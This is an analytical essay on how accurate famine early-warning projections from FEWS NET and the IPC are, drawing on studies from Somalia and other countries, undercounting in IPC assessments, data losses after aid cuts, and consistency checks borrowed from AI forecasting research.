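All these scores count a projection as correct only if it gives the exact phase. Most errors are small. Bertetti and colleagues found that only 1.3% of errors were of two phases or more, and in Somalia over 93% of each system's errors were of a single phase. However, a single phase separates Stressed from Crisis and Emergency from Famine, and decisions about aid often depend on those distinctions.

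### What the five studies found

Choularton and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *How accurate is food security early warning?*, began with Ethiopia, using projections from January 2011 to June 2017. They found that the projections were highly accurate overall, but less so in the north-east, which is often short of food, than in the west. Accuracy fell significantly during the 2015–16 El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall across much of the world. Results were mixed when areas moved from food security into crisis.

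Krishnamurthy, Choularton and Kareiva (2020) extended this work to the Horn of Africa in *Dealing with uncertainty in famine predictions*. They concluded that uncertainty in weather forecasts mattered twice as much as conflict for FEWS NET's accuracy. The worst projections came in seasons with complex weather, such as that El Niño, and in places with internal conflict, such as South Sudan. They also found that FEWS NET predicted moves into crisis better in areas where such moves were frequent, possibly because analysts understood the causes better there. Some of those moves may have been seasonal, though, and a move into Phase 3 that happens every year before the harvest is easy to predict.

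Backer and Billing covered 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found that projections were 84% accurate overall. Accuracy fell sharply as food insecurity worsened, and the errors were more often *over-projections*, in which the projected phase was more severe than the one later assessed. Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell (2024), in *Five levels of famine prevention*, report that Backer and Billing's figure for forecasts of Phase 5 was 29%. They also describe the 84% as accuracy in identifying Phase 3 or worse, whereas Backer and Billing give it as the overall figure.

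Bertetti and colleagues studied the same number of countries, 24 in Africa plus Yemen, but only from 2016 onwards, and found that projections were 78% accurate. Accuracy was 60% for South Sudan and 57% for Somalia, but about 92% for Uganda and Cameroon. It was about 3% lower from 2020 onwards than in 2017–2019, even though more and better data had become available.

| Study | Places and years | Unit | Projection tested | Exact matches |
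|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backer and Billing | 25 countries, 2009–2020 | Half-degree grid cell | FEWS NET medium-term | 84% |
| Bertetti and colleagues | 25 countries, from 2016 | District and livelihood zone | FEWS NET near-term | 78% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | FEWS NET medium-term | 61.8% |
| Seyffer and colleagues | Somalia, 2017–2025 | District | IPC first projection | 64.5% |

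Two estimates of FEWS NET's accuracy in Somalia are 57% and 61.8%. The estimates cover slightly different years, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. A change of a few points between two evaluations is therefore weak evidence that forecasting has improved or got worse.

Accuracy in Somalia also depended on the phase. When either system projected Phase 3 or Phase 4, the later assessment agreed less than half the time. After a projection of Phase 4, the later assessment more often found a lower phase than Phase 4. There were too few cases of Phase 5 to draw reliable conclusions about it.

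### Why 78% is not much better than 76%

Uganda's score is high because the country is food secure most of the time, so a forecaster who always projects Phase 1 will usually be right. Bertetti and colleagues checked for this problem across all 25 countries by scoring three simple rules alongside FEWS NET. The persistence baseline, which copies the latest assessment, scored 76%. A more pessimistic rule, which takes the worse of the last two assessments, scored 74%. Copying the assessment from the same season a year earlier scored 67%.

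FEWS NET's analysts, who use satellite images, price data and field reports, beat the persistence baseline by two percentage points. This small margin is weak evidence of how well they predict change.

Persistence is right whenever an area stays in the same phase, so its score of 76% means that about 24% of areas changed phase from one assessment to the next. Let *a* be FEWS NET's accuracy in areas that stayed the same and *b* its accuracy in areas that changed. Then

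0.76*a* + 0.24*b* = 0.78.

FEWS NET could have reached the same overall accuracy by predicting few of the changes or all of them. If it was right about every area that stayed the same, it was right about only 8% of those that changed. If it was right about 90% of the unchanged areas, it was right about 40% of the changed ones. If it was right about 71% of the unchanged areas, it could have predicted every change.

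The next table shows two invented forecasters. Each makes 1,000 forecasts, of which 760 are for areas that stay in the same phase. Forecaster A copies the last map unless a change is obvious. Forecaster B is much more willing to forecast a change.

| Forecaster | Right, no change | Right, change | Accuracy | Share of changes predicted | Share of forecast changes that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
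| Persistence | 760 | 0 | 76% | 0% | none forecast |
| A | 760 | 20 | 78% | 8% | 100% (20 of 20) |
| B | 640 | 140 | 78% | 58% | 54% (140 of 260) |

B is usually far more useful for early warning because it predicts 120 more real changes than A does, although it also forecasts 120 that don't happen. An agency can't distinguish the two from their overall accuracy alone.

A test restricted to changes of phase would show the difference if it included both of the last two columns. If evaluators looked only at areas that did change, they would reward a forecaster who predicted change everywhere. They should also separate areas that got worse from areas that improved, because a warning service exists mainly to predict moves into Phase 3 and above. They should compare the forecaster with a seasonal rule as well as persistence, so that forecasters get no credit for predicting the yearly hungry season.

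Such a test would measure the right skill, but censored outcomes would distort it more than they distort overall accuracy. When aid prevents a projected move into Phase 3, the record shows no change, which counts against the analysts and in favour of the persistence forecast.

The article *A slow rainy season onset is a reliable harbinger of drought* calls FEWS NET's current assessments the best available substitute for observations. But FEWS NET makes the projections too, and an analyst who projected Phase 3 in February may be inclined to see Phase 3 in June, which would raise FEWS NET's score. An analyst may also be reluctant to depart from the previous assessment, which would raise the score for persistence. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and either could account for a difference of two points. Seyffer and colleagues say that their own scores measure the internal consistency of each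 system and do not independently validate its forecasts.

### Why projections tend to be too severe

In Somalia, the phase FEWS NET projected was more severe than the phase later assessed in 26.6% of cases and less severe in 11.6%. For the IPC, the figures were 22.0% and 13.6%. Analysts may be erring on the side of caution or making ordinary mistakes, or aid may be preventing the outcomes they project. Projections would also appear too severe if the later assessments understated severity, and there is some evidence that they do.

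Part of the pattern would appear whatever caused the errors, because no area can turn out better than Phase 1 or worse than Phase 5. Even random errors would therefore produce under-projection among areas projected to be in the lowest phases and over-projection among those projected to be in the highest. Both systems' errors in Somalia follow this pattern, with mostly under-projection in Phases 1 and 2 and mostly over-projection in higher phases. The limits of the scale don't so easily explain why over-projection was more common overall.

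Seyffer and colleagues favour caution as the explanation, since missing a crisis can be far worse than preparing for one that doesn't come. A comparison of FEWS NET and the IPC gives this some support. The two systems rated current conditions in Somalia almost identically, with average phases of 2.26 and 2.28, but FEWS NET's projections averaged 2.43 and the IPC's only 2.30. In some southern and central districts, FEWS NET put 20–30% of projected months in Phase 4 or worse, compared with 0–10% for the IPC. Aid is unlikely to explain this difference, because it changed conditions in the same districts whichever system had made the forecast. The difference is more likely to come from how the two systems make projections, or from the different periods their projections cover.

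Making the main projection more severe to be safe does not fit well with FEWS NET's stated method, however, which leaves the worse scenarios to a separate "Risk of Famine" statement. If analysts do this, users who add their own safety margin will count the same risk twice.

Ordinary mistakes account for some of the errors, because evaluators have traced several of them to a cause. In the second half of 2019, forecasters badly misjudged the rains in Somalia, where a long drought was followed by far more rain than usual and flash floods that drove people from their homes. In the summer of 2020, analysts overestimated how quickly COVID-19 would worsen hunger, and projected Phase 4 in parts of Yemen and Sudan where it did not occur. Bertetti and colleagues found that this was FEWS NET's largest drop in accuracy. In Somalia, the largest errors tended to come near the end of a major drought or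 just after it, including in 2018, when FEWS NET's projections were too severe in more than 30 districts. Analysts seem to have expected the effects of drought to last longer than they did. Such an over-projection can repeat the persistence baseline's mistake of projecting that a bad situation will continue when it is about to improve.

But aid, which often arrives in large amounts late in a drought, may also explain a recovery that the forecaster did not expect. Howe and colleagues suggest that Phase 5 forecasts may have scored low because they prompted enough action, even if late, to prevent famine. Seyffer and colleagues doubt that this had much effect in Somalia, because agencies there had made only limited use of anticipatory action (aid released on a forecast, before a disaster has fully struck).

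Ordinary emergency aid can also prevent a projected outcome, and Somalia received a great deal of it. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026), the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, used to feed about two million Somalis a month with the help of US funding. Projections would already have allowed for some of this aid, so its effect on their accuracy depends on how much more arrived than the analysts had assumed.

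Without that information, we can only say how much aid could change the accuracy scores. If aid explains none of the over-projections in Somalia, FEWS NET's accuracy remains 61.8%. If it explains all of them, and every match would also have been a match without the extra aid, accuracy rises to 88.4%. The IPC's accuracy ranges from 64.5% to 86.5% under the same assumptions. Each system could therefore be mediocre or very good at predicting what would happen without extra aid.

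### Data that would separate the explanations

An evaluator would need three records for each district and month: the aid analysts assumed in the projection, the aid people received, and the actual rainfall, prices and fighting. The explanations imply different patterns in these data.

| Explanation | Where over-projection should be most common |
|---|---|
| Aid prevented the outcome | Where more aid arrived than analysts had assumed |
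| Ordinary mistakes | Where assumptions about rain, prices or conflict were wrong, with or without extra aid |
| Deliberate caution | Where missing a crisis would be most costly, even when aid and all the other assumptions were right |

Aid totals alone would not be enough, because the worst-hit places tend to get the most aid. The most informative cases would again be those where similar districts had equally severe projections but some, by accident, received no aid.

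Of the five studies, only Backer and Billing's uses data on aid. They found that humanitarian assistance, climate and violent conflict all appeared to be connected with the errors in the projections. This makes it harder to dismiss aid as an explanation. But the connection is not enough to work out how many of the projected crises aid prevented, which also requires knowing what the analysts had assumed.

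Some of the necessary records exist or are in development. FEWS NET's Somalia report for April 2026, *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026), includes an annex on projected phases and areas receiving significant aid. (The gu is Somalia's main rainy season, from about April to June.) FEWS NET (2026) is also building a structured database of its assumptions. If the database records how much aid analysts expected in each area, evaluators could check that assumption separately from the rest of the forecast.

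Recent aid cuts offer another test. NPR reports that the number of people WFP feeds each month in Somalia has fallen from two million to 350,000. If unplanned aid prevented many of the projected crises, over-projection should become less common now that there is little money for such aid. One early result is consistent with this. For April to June 2026, the IPC had projected that 5.5 million Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse, and the later figure was about 6 million, as ARY News reported in *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026). Aid was reaching only 12% of them. But the rains were also worse than expected, which would explain the error just as well. Separating the two explanations would take many such comparisons, which depend on both systems continuing to publish.

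### The record is getting thinner

The 2025 shutdown of FEWS NET affected both the February and June assessment cycles, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). Each comparison needs a projection from one cycle and an assessment from the next. Losing two cycles in a row prevents three comparisons: October's projection with February's assessment, February's with June's, and June's with October's.

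The shutdown also forced some agencies to switch from FEWS NET's projections to the IPC's. Seyffer and colleagues warn that this switch can affect the timing of funding, even though both systems use the same five phases. In Somalia between 2017 and 2025, a trigger set at Phase 4 would have gone off considerably more often with FEWS NET's projections than with the IPC's.

In August 2026, FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of its regular brief on food aid needs. In *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation*, Shah (2026) wrote that 38.1 million people in those three countries were expected to be in a food crisis or worse that year. The State Department told NPR that FEWS NET's coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. On 31 August, it said that reporting on all three countries would resume in September. Jeremy Konyndyk,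 a former senior US aid official who now leads Refugees International, accused the government of not wanting its own system to document the harm done by its aid cuts. FEWS NET had also published nothing on Gaza since autumn 2025.

Whatever the motive, such gaps can distort the scores. Somalia had the lowest accuracy of the 25 countries that Bertetti and colleagues studied. If each country counted equally, dropping Somalia would raise the average by nearly one point, about half of FEWS NET's lead over persistence, without any improvement in the forecasts. The lost comparisons would also be the most useful ones, because phases change often in Somalia and aid there has just fallen steeply.

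The remaining assessments are based on fewer surveys. WFP carried out 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million the year before, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026), which WFP's head of food security analysis co-wrote. WFP's data teams have cut household surveys from two rounds a year to one, reduced sample sizes, and stopped monitoring some areas that seemed less vulnerable. In Sudan, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place, although parts of the country were in famine. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries could collect new survey data for the March 2026 round of the Cadre Harmonisé, the region's counterpart to the IPC, according to preliminary reports cited by the World Bank.

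Fewer surveys could raise or lower measured accuracy. Small samples make assessments more erratic, so good projections will match them less often. But analysts without a new survey may rely more on their earlier projections, and their assessments will then match those projections more often, whether or not the projections were right. The International Food Policy Research Institute's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) argues that AI, modelling and satellite data can help to fill the gaps but cannot replace regular data from the ground. Filling in a missing assessment with a model also makes it harder to check a forecast, because the two may use much of the same information.

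Missing data also explain most of the apparent fall in global hunger, from 343 million people in 2024 to 318 million in 2025, according to ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025*. Of the 65 countries and territories selected for the 2026 Global Report on Food Crises, 18 had no usable figures. The World Bank estimates that about 44 million people in those places were in Phase 3 or worse in 2025, more than the apparent fall of 25 million.

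## Checks that need no true answer

Even with a complete series of assessments, evaluators would still be comparing one judgment with another. They can also test for *internal consistency* by checking whether the judgments agree with the evidence behind them, the published rules and one another. These tests can reveal a problem even when nobody knows the right answer.

### The IPC's accuracy study

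In 2022, the IPC commissioned the first external study of its own accuracy, published as Lentz, Baylis and colleagues' *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses* (2024). AFI stands for acute food insecurity and AMN for acute malnutrition. The researchers wrote that the ideal test would compare each classification with what everyone living in the area went through. Because nobody can do that, they concluded that no true measure of accuracy exists and studied consistency instead.

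The study had four main questions about acute food insecurity. The EDGE Lab (2024), led by one of the study's authors, summarises the answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What do the survey indicators imply about an area's phase? | They often disagree, so the working group's debate matters a great deal |
| How do working groups use the indicators? | Their phases fit the IPC's manual closely, but on average they count fewer people in Phase 3 or worse than the reference points imply |
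| What influences the result? | Groups don't systematically ignore any indicator, but they treat indicators differently from case to case, and count fewer people when the indicators are noisier |
| How do projections compare with later assessments? | They are not systematically too high or too low |

Surveys commonly use five indicators, and they disagree widely. The Food Consumption Score records how often a household ate various kinds of food in the past week, and the Household Dietary Diversity Score counts the kinds it ate in a day. The reduced Coping Strategies Index covers short-term measures such as skipping meals. The Household Hunger Scale has three questions about going without food, and the Livelihood Coping Strategies indicator covers steps such as selling livestock or tools. In a working paper, *Inside the black box*, the same team compared what these indicators implied in 1,849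 assessments. In areas where the group had put 30% of people in Phase 3 or worse, the reduced Coping Strategies Index alone implied about 20%, and the Food Consumption Score alone about 67%.

Only 56 of the 1,849 classifications (3%) fell outside the range of phases that the indicators allowed under the manual. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the range usually covered two or three phases and was easy to stay within. When groups chose Phase 2, 48% of their indicators pointed to Phase 2 and 43% to Phase 3 or 4. Fewer than half of all classifications matched the phase that most of the indicators supported.

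### Too many areas just below the line

The finding that groups count too few people surprised many users of the IPC. Michelson, Lentz and colleagues had interviewed 21 people who worked for the IPC, its partners or its donors, and a common worry was that groups inflated their figures to attract money. The team tested this in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (*Nature Food*, December 2025), using 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries, made between 2017 and 2023 and covering 917 million people.

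The researchers first looked at the 20% threshold between Phase 2 and Phase 3. Most groups round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%. Hunger does not change abruptly at 20%, so with thousands of areas, the number of areas recorded at each share should rise and fall smoothly. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these numbers, leaving out the points near the threshold in turn, to estimate the pattern without a threshold. Economists use the same method to find people who report incomes just below the point where a higher tax rate begins.

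There were 46% more areas at 15% than the curve predicted, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. The number at 20% was only 3% below the curve, a difference that could be chance. A group that wanted to attract aid would instead tend to record 20% or slightly more.

This is good evidence that the threshold affects what groups write down. But a group trying to stay below the line could do so most easily with an area at 20%, and hardly any areas are missing there. Perhaps groups also moved areas from 25% to 20%, replacing the ones that moved down, or perhaps the curve is slightly wrong. The excess could also come from the order of the discussion rather than an attempt to stay below the line. A group that first agrees that an area is Stressed and then fills in the percentage can't write more than 15% without contradicting itself. Even then, the group might have been too cautious about the phase.

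The discussion section of the authors' manuscript overstates one implication when it says that 46% of the locations now in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or worse. The 46% is the excess over the number of areas predicted at 15%. If the curve is right, about 32% of the areas recorded at 15% are surplus (46 out of every 146), and the test finds no such surplus among Phase 2 areas recorded at lower shares.

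The excess is also evidence of the nudging that would spoil the natural experiment of comparing districts on either side of the 20% threshold.

### Who is missed, and compared with what

By the researchers' rough calculation, moving areas across the threshold explains only about 6.5% of the undercount. To estimate the total undercount, they used the 1,849 assessments, from 15 countries, for which they had the underlying indicators, and calculated two figures for each area. The first is the average of the shares implied by the indicators. The second is the highest share implied by any one indicator, on the principle that a household that is hungry by any measure has a right to help.

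Suppose four indicators put 20%, 35%, 45% and 60% of a district's 100,000 people in Phase 3 or worse, and the working group settles on 30%, or 30,000 people. The group has missed 10,000 people compared with the indicators' average of 40%, and 30,000 compared with the worst indicator.

Across the 1,849 assessments, the groups counted 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse, compared with 293.1 million using the average of the indicators and 488.2 million using the worst indicator. The groups' count is 22.6% (66.2 million people) lower than the average-based figure, which is the source of the headline that the IPC misses about one acutely hungry person in five. The IPC misses more than half if the worst indicator is used instead. The authors prefer the average and treat the worst-indicator figure as an upper limit.

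The totals add up several rounds of assessment, so they count some people more than once and are not the number hungry at any one time. Extending the "one in five" to the other 7,500 or so assessments assumes that those were similar. In the study's own comparison they mostly were, except that areas with indicator data tended to have more conflict.

The larger assumption is that the average of the indicators is closer to the truth than the group's figure. The authors acknowledge that they can't observe true food insecurity and that their average may be too high in some countries. The IPC trains its analysts not to take simple averages, and working groups could defend their lower figures in several ways:

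- **Conditions may have improved.** If rain or food aid arrived between the survey and the meeting, the group should go below the survey. The authors could examine aid only in Afghanistan, where the evidence of an effect was weak but they could not rule one out.
- **Some indicators may not suit the place.** Eating wild plants is a sign of desperation in some areas and ordinary in others. The group in Tete, Mozambique, discounted poor Food Consumption Scores for a similar reason.
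- **The cut-offs may be too strict.** An indicator can rank households correctly and still put too many of them in Phase 3.

The average stayed above the groups' figures when each indicator was left out in turn, so a single bad indicator is unlikely to explain the gap. This check is less effective at ruling out two indicators that err in the same direction, and both the Food Consumption Score and the livelihood indicator were usually well above the groups' figures.

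*Inside the black box* also found some evidence that groups in the same country weighted the indicators differently from one round to the next. Local knowledge can justify giving an indicator less weight in Sudan than in Guatemala, but it is a less convincing reason for changing the weights in one place over time. Where the indicators disagreed more, undercounts were larger and overcounts were smaller. This suggests that uncertain groups choose a lower number, since a general loss of accuracy would have increased errors in both directions.

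Kathy Baylis, who co-wrote the study, thinks groups underestimate food insecurity because they fear being accused of exaggerating, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. This fits the interviews, but nobody outside the meetings has observed it. I would put more weight on the direction of the bias than on its size, because changing the standard from the average indicator to the worst one raises the number of people missed from 66 million to 261 million.

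### Whether projections really run high

An undercount in current assessments changes what the comparisons with projections mean. If P is the projected share of people in Phase 3 or worse, A the share in the later assessment and T the true share, then

P − A = (P − T) + (T − A).

Evaluators measure P − A, the projection minus the later assessment. The forecaster is responsible only for P − T, the projection minus the true share. The rest, T − A, is the amount by which the assessment falls short. Suppose a projection puts 25% of a district's people in Phase 3 or worse and the later assessment puts 20% there. The projection looks five points too high, but if assessments miss 22.6% of acutely hungry people, the true share was about 26% and the projection was slightly too low.

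This could explain some of the projections that appeared too severe, but probably not the most serious ones. Michelson and colleagues found no undercount of people in Phase 4 or worse, whereas Backer and Billing found that projections became less accurate, and tended to be too severe, as food insecurity worsened. An undercount confined to Phase 3 can't explain cases where analysts projected Emergency (Phase 4) and the later assessment found Crisis (Phase 3).

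The explanation also requires assessments to understate hunger by more than projections do. Analysts start a projection from current conditions, so if they understate those, the projection may contain the same error. The two errors would then cancel in P − A, even though both figures would be too low.

Something like this seems to happen at the IPC, where the accuracy study found no systematic difference between projections and the assessments that followed. Most of the evidence for over-projection concerns FEWS NET, so it need not contradict this result. In Somalia, where Seyffer and colleagues compared the two systems, the IPC's projections were on average only slightly more severe than its assessments, which is compatible with no systematic difference across many countries.

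If IPC projections match the later assessments on average, and those assessments miss a fifth of the people in crisis, then the projections also miss about a fifth. The system would look unbiased by its own standard while underestimating hunger, whereas its critics suspect it of overestimating. FEWS NET's tendency to over-project relative to assessments is well documented, but we don't know how much of that gap would remain if the assessments were right.

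### When two instruments agree

Evaluators can also measure the same thing in two ways. Agreement is most informative if the two methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

Maxwell, Hailey and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying Acute Food Insecurity Using the Household Hunger Scale*, checked the Household Hunger Scale, which matters most for famine because it is the only one of the usual five indicators that can separate households in Phase 5 from those in Phase 4. Households answer three questions about how often in the past 30 days there was no food in the house, somebody went to bed hungry, or somebody went a whole day and night without eating. The answers give a score from 0 to 6, and 5 or 6 indicates Phase 5.

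The researchers looked for the worst-off households in 35 places in Kenya, Somalia and South Sudan. They interviewed each household at length about its food, work, health and recent deaths, and measured young children for malnutrition. Every evening the team discussed the day's households and assigned each a phase using the IPC's definitions. They then compared these judgments with the scores for 331 households.

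The scale agreed with the team on 74.6% of households, and all but one of the disagreements were by a single phase. However, the team could not choose between two phases for more than a quarter of the households, and it counted either phase as agreement. Excluding those borderline households, the scale matched the team's judgment for 164 households, or about half the full sample.

The borderline cases matter even more at the threshold of famine, between Phases 4 and 5. The scale put 33 households in Phase 5. If the cases the team left undecided between the two phases all belong in Phase 5, 19 of those 33 classifications were correct, a precision of 58%. If they all belong in Phase 4, only 8 were correct, or 24%. The difference comes entirely from the standard, since the scale's classifications are the same in both calculations.

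The two methods were also not fully independent. The team asked the scale's questions during the same interviews and reviewed the answers at the same evening meetings, which may have raised the agreement. The researchers also had to interpret the questions. For example, they decided that drinking a cup of tea counted as eating only if the tea had milk in it.

Indicators often agree because they measure similar things. *Comparing Household Food Security Indicators*, from the US-funded nutrition project FANTA, found the strongest correlations between the two indicators of dietary variety (0.59) and between the hunger scale and the coping index (0.50), both of which reflect how much people eat. For other pairs the correlation was 0.3 or less. A low correlation doesn't show that either indicator is faulty, because the two may measure different things. For example, a family can eat plenty of maize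 and almost nothing else.

The World Food Programme (WFP) has its own method, CARI, which avoids the debate by using a formula. It scores each household's current diet and capacity to cope, then averages the two scores. *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems* (Rose and Collins, 2025), a WFP-sponsored report, compared CARI with the IPC in 1,044 areas of 11 countries. On average, CARI put 42% of people in its two worst classes, which correspond roughly to IPC Phases 3 and 4, while the IPC put 29% in those phases.

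| Country | IPC | CARI | Correlation between the two rankings of areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 38% | 70% | 0.62 |
| Pakistan | 26% | 58% | 0.56 |
| Ethiopia | 27% | 36% | 0.08 |
| Guatemala | 22% | 23% | 0.91 |
| Zimbabwe | 26% | 17% | 0.34 |
| All 11 countries | 29% | 42% | 0.58 |

If the only difference were that the IPC counted fewer people everywhere, both methods would rank areas in the same order. The rankings nearly match in Guatemala but are almost unrelated in Ethiopia, where an agency with food for only the ten worst areas would send it to different places depending on the method.

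Rose and Collins also compared their results with the accuracy study's. In seven of the eight countries that both covered, the IPC figure was on the same side of the calculated one in both studies, usually below it. The studies are not fully independent evidence of the undercount, because both average survey indicators, three of which are the same, and WFP surveys also supply much of the IPC's data. If the cut-offs for the Food Consumption Score are too strict for people with monotonous diets, as some of Rose and Collins's interviewees suspected, both averages will be too high.

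### Consistency checks on AI models

Computer scientists have used the same approach for AI models whose answers nobody can grade. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) pointed out that a person who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. They tested chess engines, language models that forecast events, and models that make legal judgments.

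All the models failed some of the tests. A chess engine that plays better than any human gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, though a record can only stand or improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

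These checks have an advantage over the ones for hunger. Two hunger indicators can disagree because they measure different things, but if two forecasts break a law of probability, at least one must be wrong. Suppose an AI advisor gives a government these three forecasts for a district:

- The chance that the rains fail is 50%.
- If the rains fail, the chance of famine is 40%.
- The chance that the rains fail and famine follows is 10%.

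The first two probabilities imply that the third should be 20%, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A trader who could bet at the advisor's odds would make money whatever happened. In the table below, each full bet pays 100 cents if it wins. The bet on famine if the rains fail is cancelled when the rains don't fail.

| Trade | Rains fail, famine | Rains fail, no famine | Rains don't fail |
|---|---|---|---|
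| Buy "rains fail and famine" for 10 cents | +90 | −10 | −10 |
| Sell "famine if the rains fail" for 40 cents | −60 | +40 | 0 |
| Sell four-tenths of a bet on "rains fail" at 50 cents | −20 | −20 | +20 |
| Total profit in cents | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to measure inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning. Their system writes sets of logically related questions, collects a model's forecasts and calculates the score without waiting for any of the events.

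They then tested whether consistency was related to accuracy, using questions whose answers were known. Models with more consistent forecasts generally had better Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. The link was strong for checks on conditional probabilities, like the one above, and weaker for some others. The researchers had tested only a limited set of models and cautioned that the pattern might not hold for later ones.

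The link between consistency and accuracy is also a correlation across models. More capable models may be better at both logic and forecasting, in which case making a particular model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate. The advisor in the example could remove the contradiction by raising the third forecast to 20%, cutting the chance of failed rains to 25%, or cutting the chance of famine after failed rains to 20%. Logic alone can't show which correction is right. Training a model to pass these checks could therefore weaken the link that makes them useful.

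A consistent advisor can also be badly wrong. Suppose another advisor puts the chance of failed rains at 10%, the chance of famine if they fail at 10%, and the chance of both at 1%. These forecasts are consistent, so no trader could exploit them through logic alone. But if the true figures are 50%, 40% and 20%, the advisor has underestimated the chance of both twentyfold. An advisor that said 50%, 40% and 10% would fail the check but be much closer to the truth.

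### Scoring forecasters on each other's answers

Consistency checks find contradictions but give forecasters little reason to work hard on a question whose answer will never be known. To give them a reason, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, who are in turn trying to predict the first group's median.

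If the groups can't communicate, the truth is the obvious answer for them to converge on. If a forecaster thinks a district has a 60% chance of famine without aid, and expects capable people with the same evidence to reach a similar figure, their best answer is 60%. The method can therefore reward forecasts of what would happen without action, which ordinary scoring can't do.

Karger and his co-authors first tested reciprocal scoring on questions that had answers. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right, and more accurate than a comparison group with neither incentive. They then used the method to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, outcomes that can't all occur.

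The first experiment is encouraging, but it can't show that the method works equally well on questions whose answers are never observed. People who forecast elections or prices have usually seen how similar questions turned out, and can expect others to have learned from them too. But nobody has seen how a district that received aid would have fared without it.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has just visited the district and found the grain stores empty may believe that the chance of famine is 80%. If the other group hasn't heard about the stores and is likely to say 40%, the forecaster will score better by saying 40%. Because forecasts are scored against the other group's answers, errors that both groups share also go unpenalized. If both overestimate how well families can cope, they can still earn perfect scores by agreeing exactly.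 This is a particular risk with AI advisors, because models trained on much the same text may predict one another's answers well without being right.

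## What happened after famine warnings in Somalia and Gaza

Averages over thousands of forecasts leave out what the forecasters assumed, what donors did and how the weather turned out. These details matter because most famine warnings are *conditional*, meaning they forecast famine if certain things happen, such as failed rains or a cut in aid. If those conditions never arise, the absence of famine doesn't count against the forecast, but an evaluator can still check which conditions arose and ask why the others didn't.

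### Somalia in 2011 and 2017

In August 2010, FEWS NET and the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), a UN-managed body that surveys hunger in Somalia, began warning of poor harvests and severe hunger. The UN declared famine in July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012), by Hillbruner and Moloney, describes 11 months of early warning, including a specific famine warning in March 2011. According to ENN, a network that publishes on nutrition in emergencies, the March alert forecast localised famine under its worst-case assumptions, and a critical situation until May or June even with average rains.

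The rains in Somalia failed for a second season, and most of the aid money came too late. DuBois, Harvey and Taylor (2018) calculated in *Rapid Real-Time Review* that by the end of June, the UN's 2011 appeal for the country had received only 21% of the funds it eventually raised.

*Constraints and Complexities of Information and Analysis in Humanitarian Emergencies* (Hailey, Kim and colleagues, 2018) traces much of the delay to counter-terrorism policy. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled southern Somalia and was on the US list of terrorist organisations, so aid agencies did not know what would happen to them if the group obtained their supplies. The United States had ended food aid to the south in 2009, and al-Shabaab had expelled WFP and others. Aid organisations also had few incentives to prevent a crisis and much to lose by warning of one that didn't happen.

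The 2011 famine is therefore close to what happens when no one acts on a warning, and it supports the forecasters. But it is a single, atypical case. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, identify war as the main factor that turned a food crisis into a famine. War also kept aid out, so we can't infer from this famine what an equally severe drought would have done in a peaceful district that received no aid.

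In January 2017, FEWS NET and FSNAU issued another pre-famine warning. Donors moved much faster this time, and no famine followed. Britain approved £10 million in January and £100 million more in February. By the end of June, the UN appeal had received 62% of its eventual total.

DuBois and colleagues reviewed the response for Britain's aid department, using 73 interviews, documents and monitoring data, but they did not visit Somalia. They begin their summary by saying that British funding helped to avert a potential famine, but later admit that nobody can say definitively that the aid averted one. Famine might not have occurred even with a less generous response, and Somalis' own efforts might have been enough. For instance, Somalis abroad sent home much more money than the aid was worth.

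People in the department and the aid agencies had no doubt that the response had averted a famine, but several outsiders were less sure. DuBois and colleagues called whether it had done so "the wrong question", because asking it encourages donors to wait for predictions of catastrophe when preventing many deaths should be reason enough to act. That is a good argument about when to send aid, but it doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because the number of deaths prevented also depends on what would have happened without the aid.

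Somalia's 2011 crisis cannot reliably show what would have happened in 2017 without early aid. In figures that Hailey and colleagues reproduce, the number of Somalis in Phase 3 or worse was similar in both years, at 3.1 million in mid-2011 and 3.3 million in mid-2017, but the number in Phase 5 fell from 494,000 to none. Early aid would be the obvious explanation if the two crises had been alike in other ways. But the 2017 drought hit the north harder, Somalia had a more capable government by then, and the later figures include displaced people whom the earlier ones left out.

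### The projection for late 2022

The September 2022 projection is much easier to examine, because the Famine Review Committee listed its assumptions and revisited them three months later. According to *Famine projected in Somalia* (Button, 2022), the IPC had never before projected a famine without one already under way. The projection covered rural people in Baidoa and Burhakaba and newly arrived displaced people in Baidoa town, from October to December.

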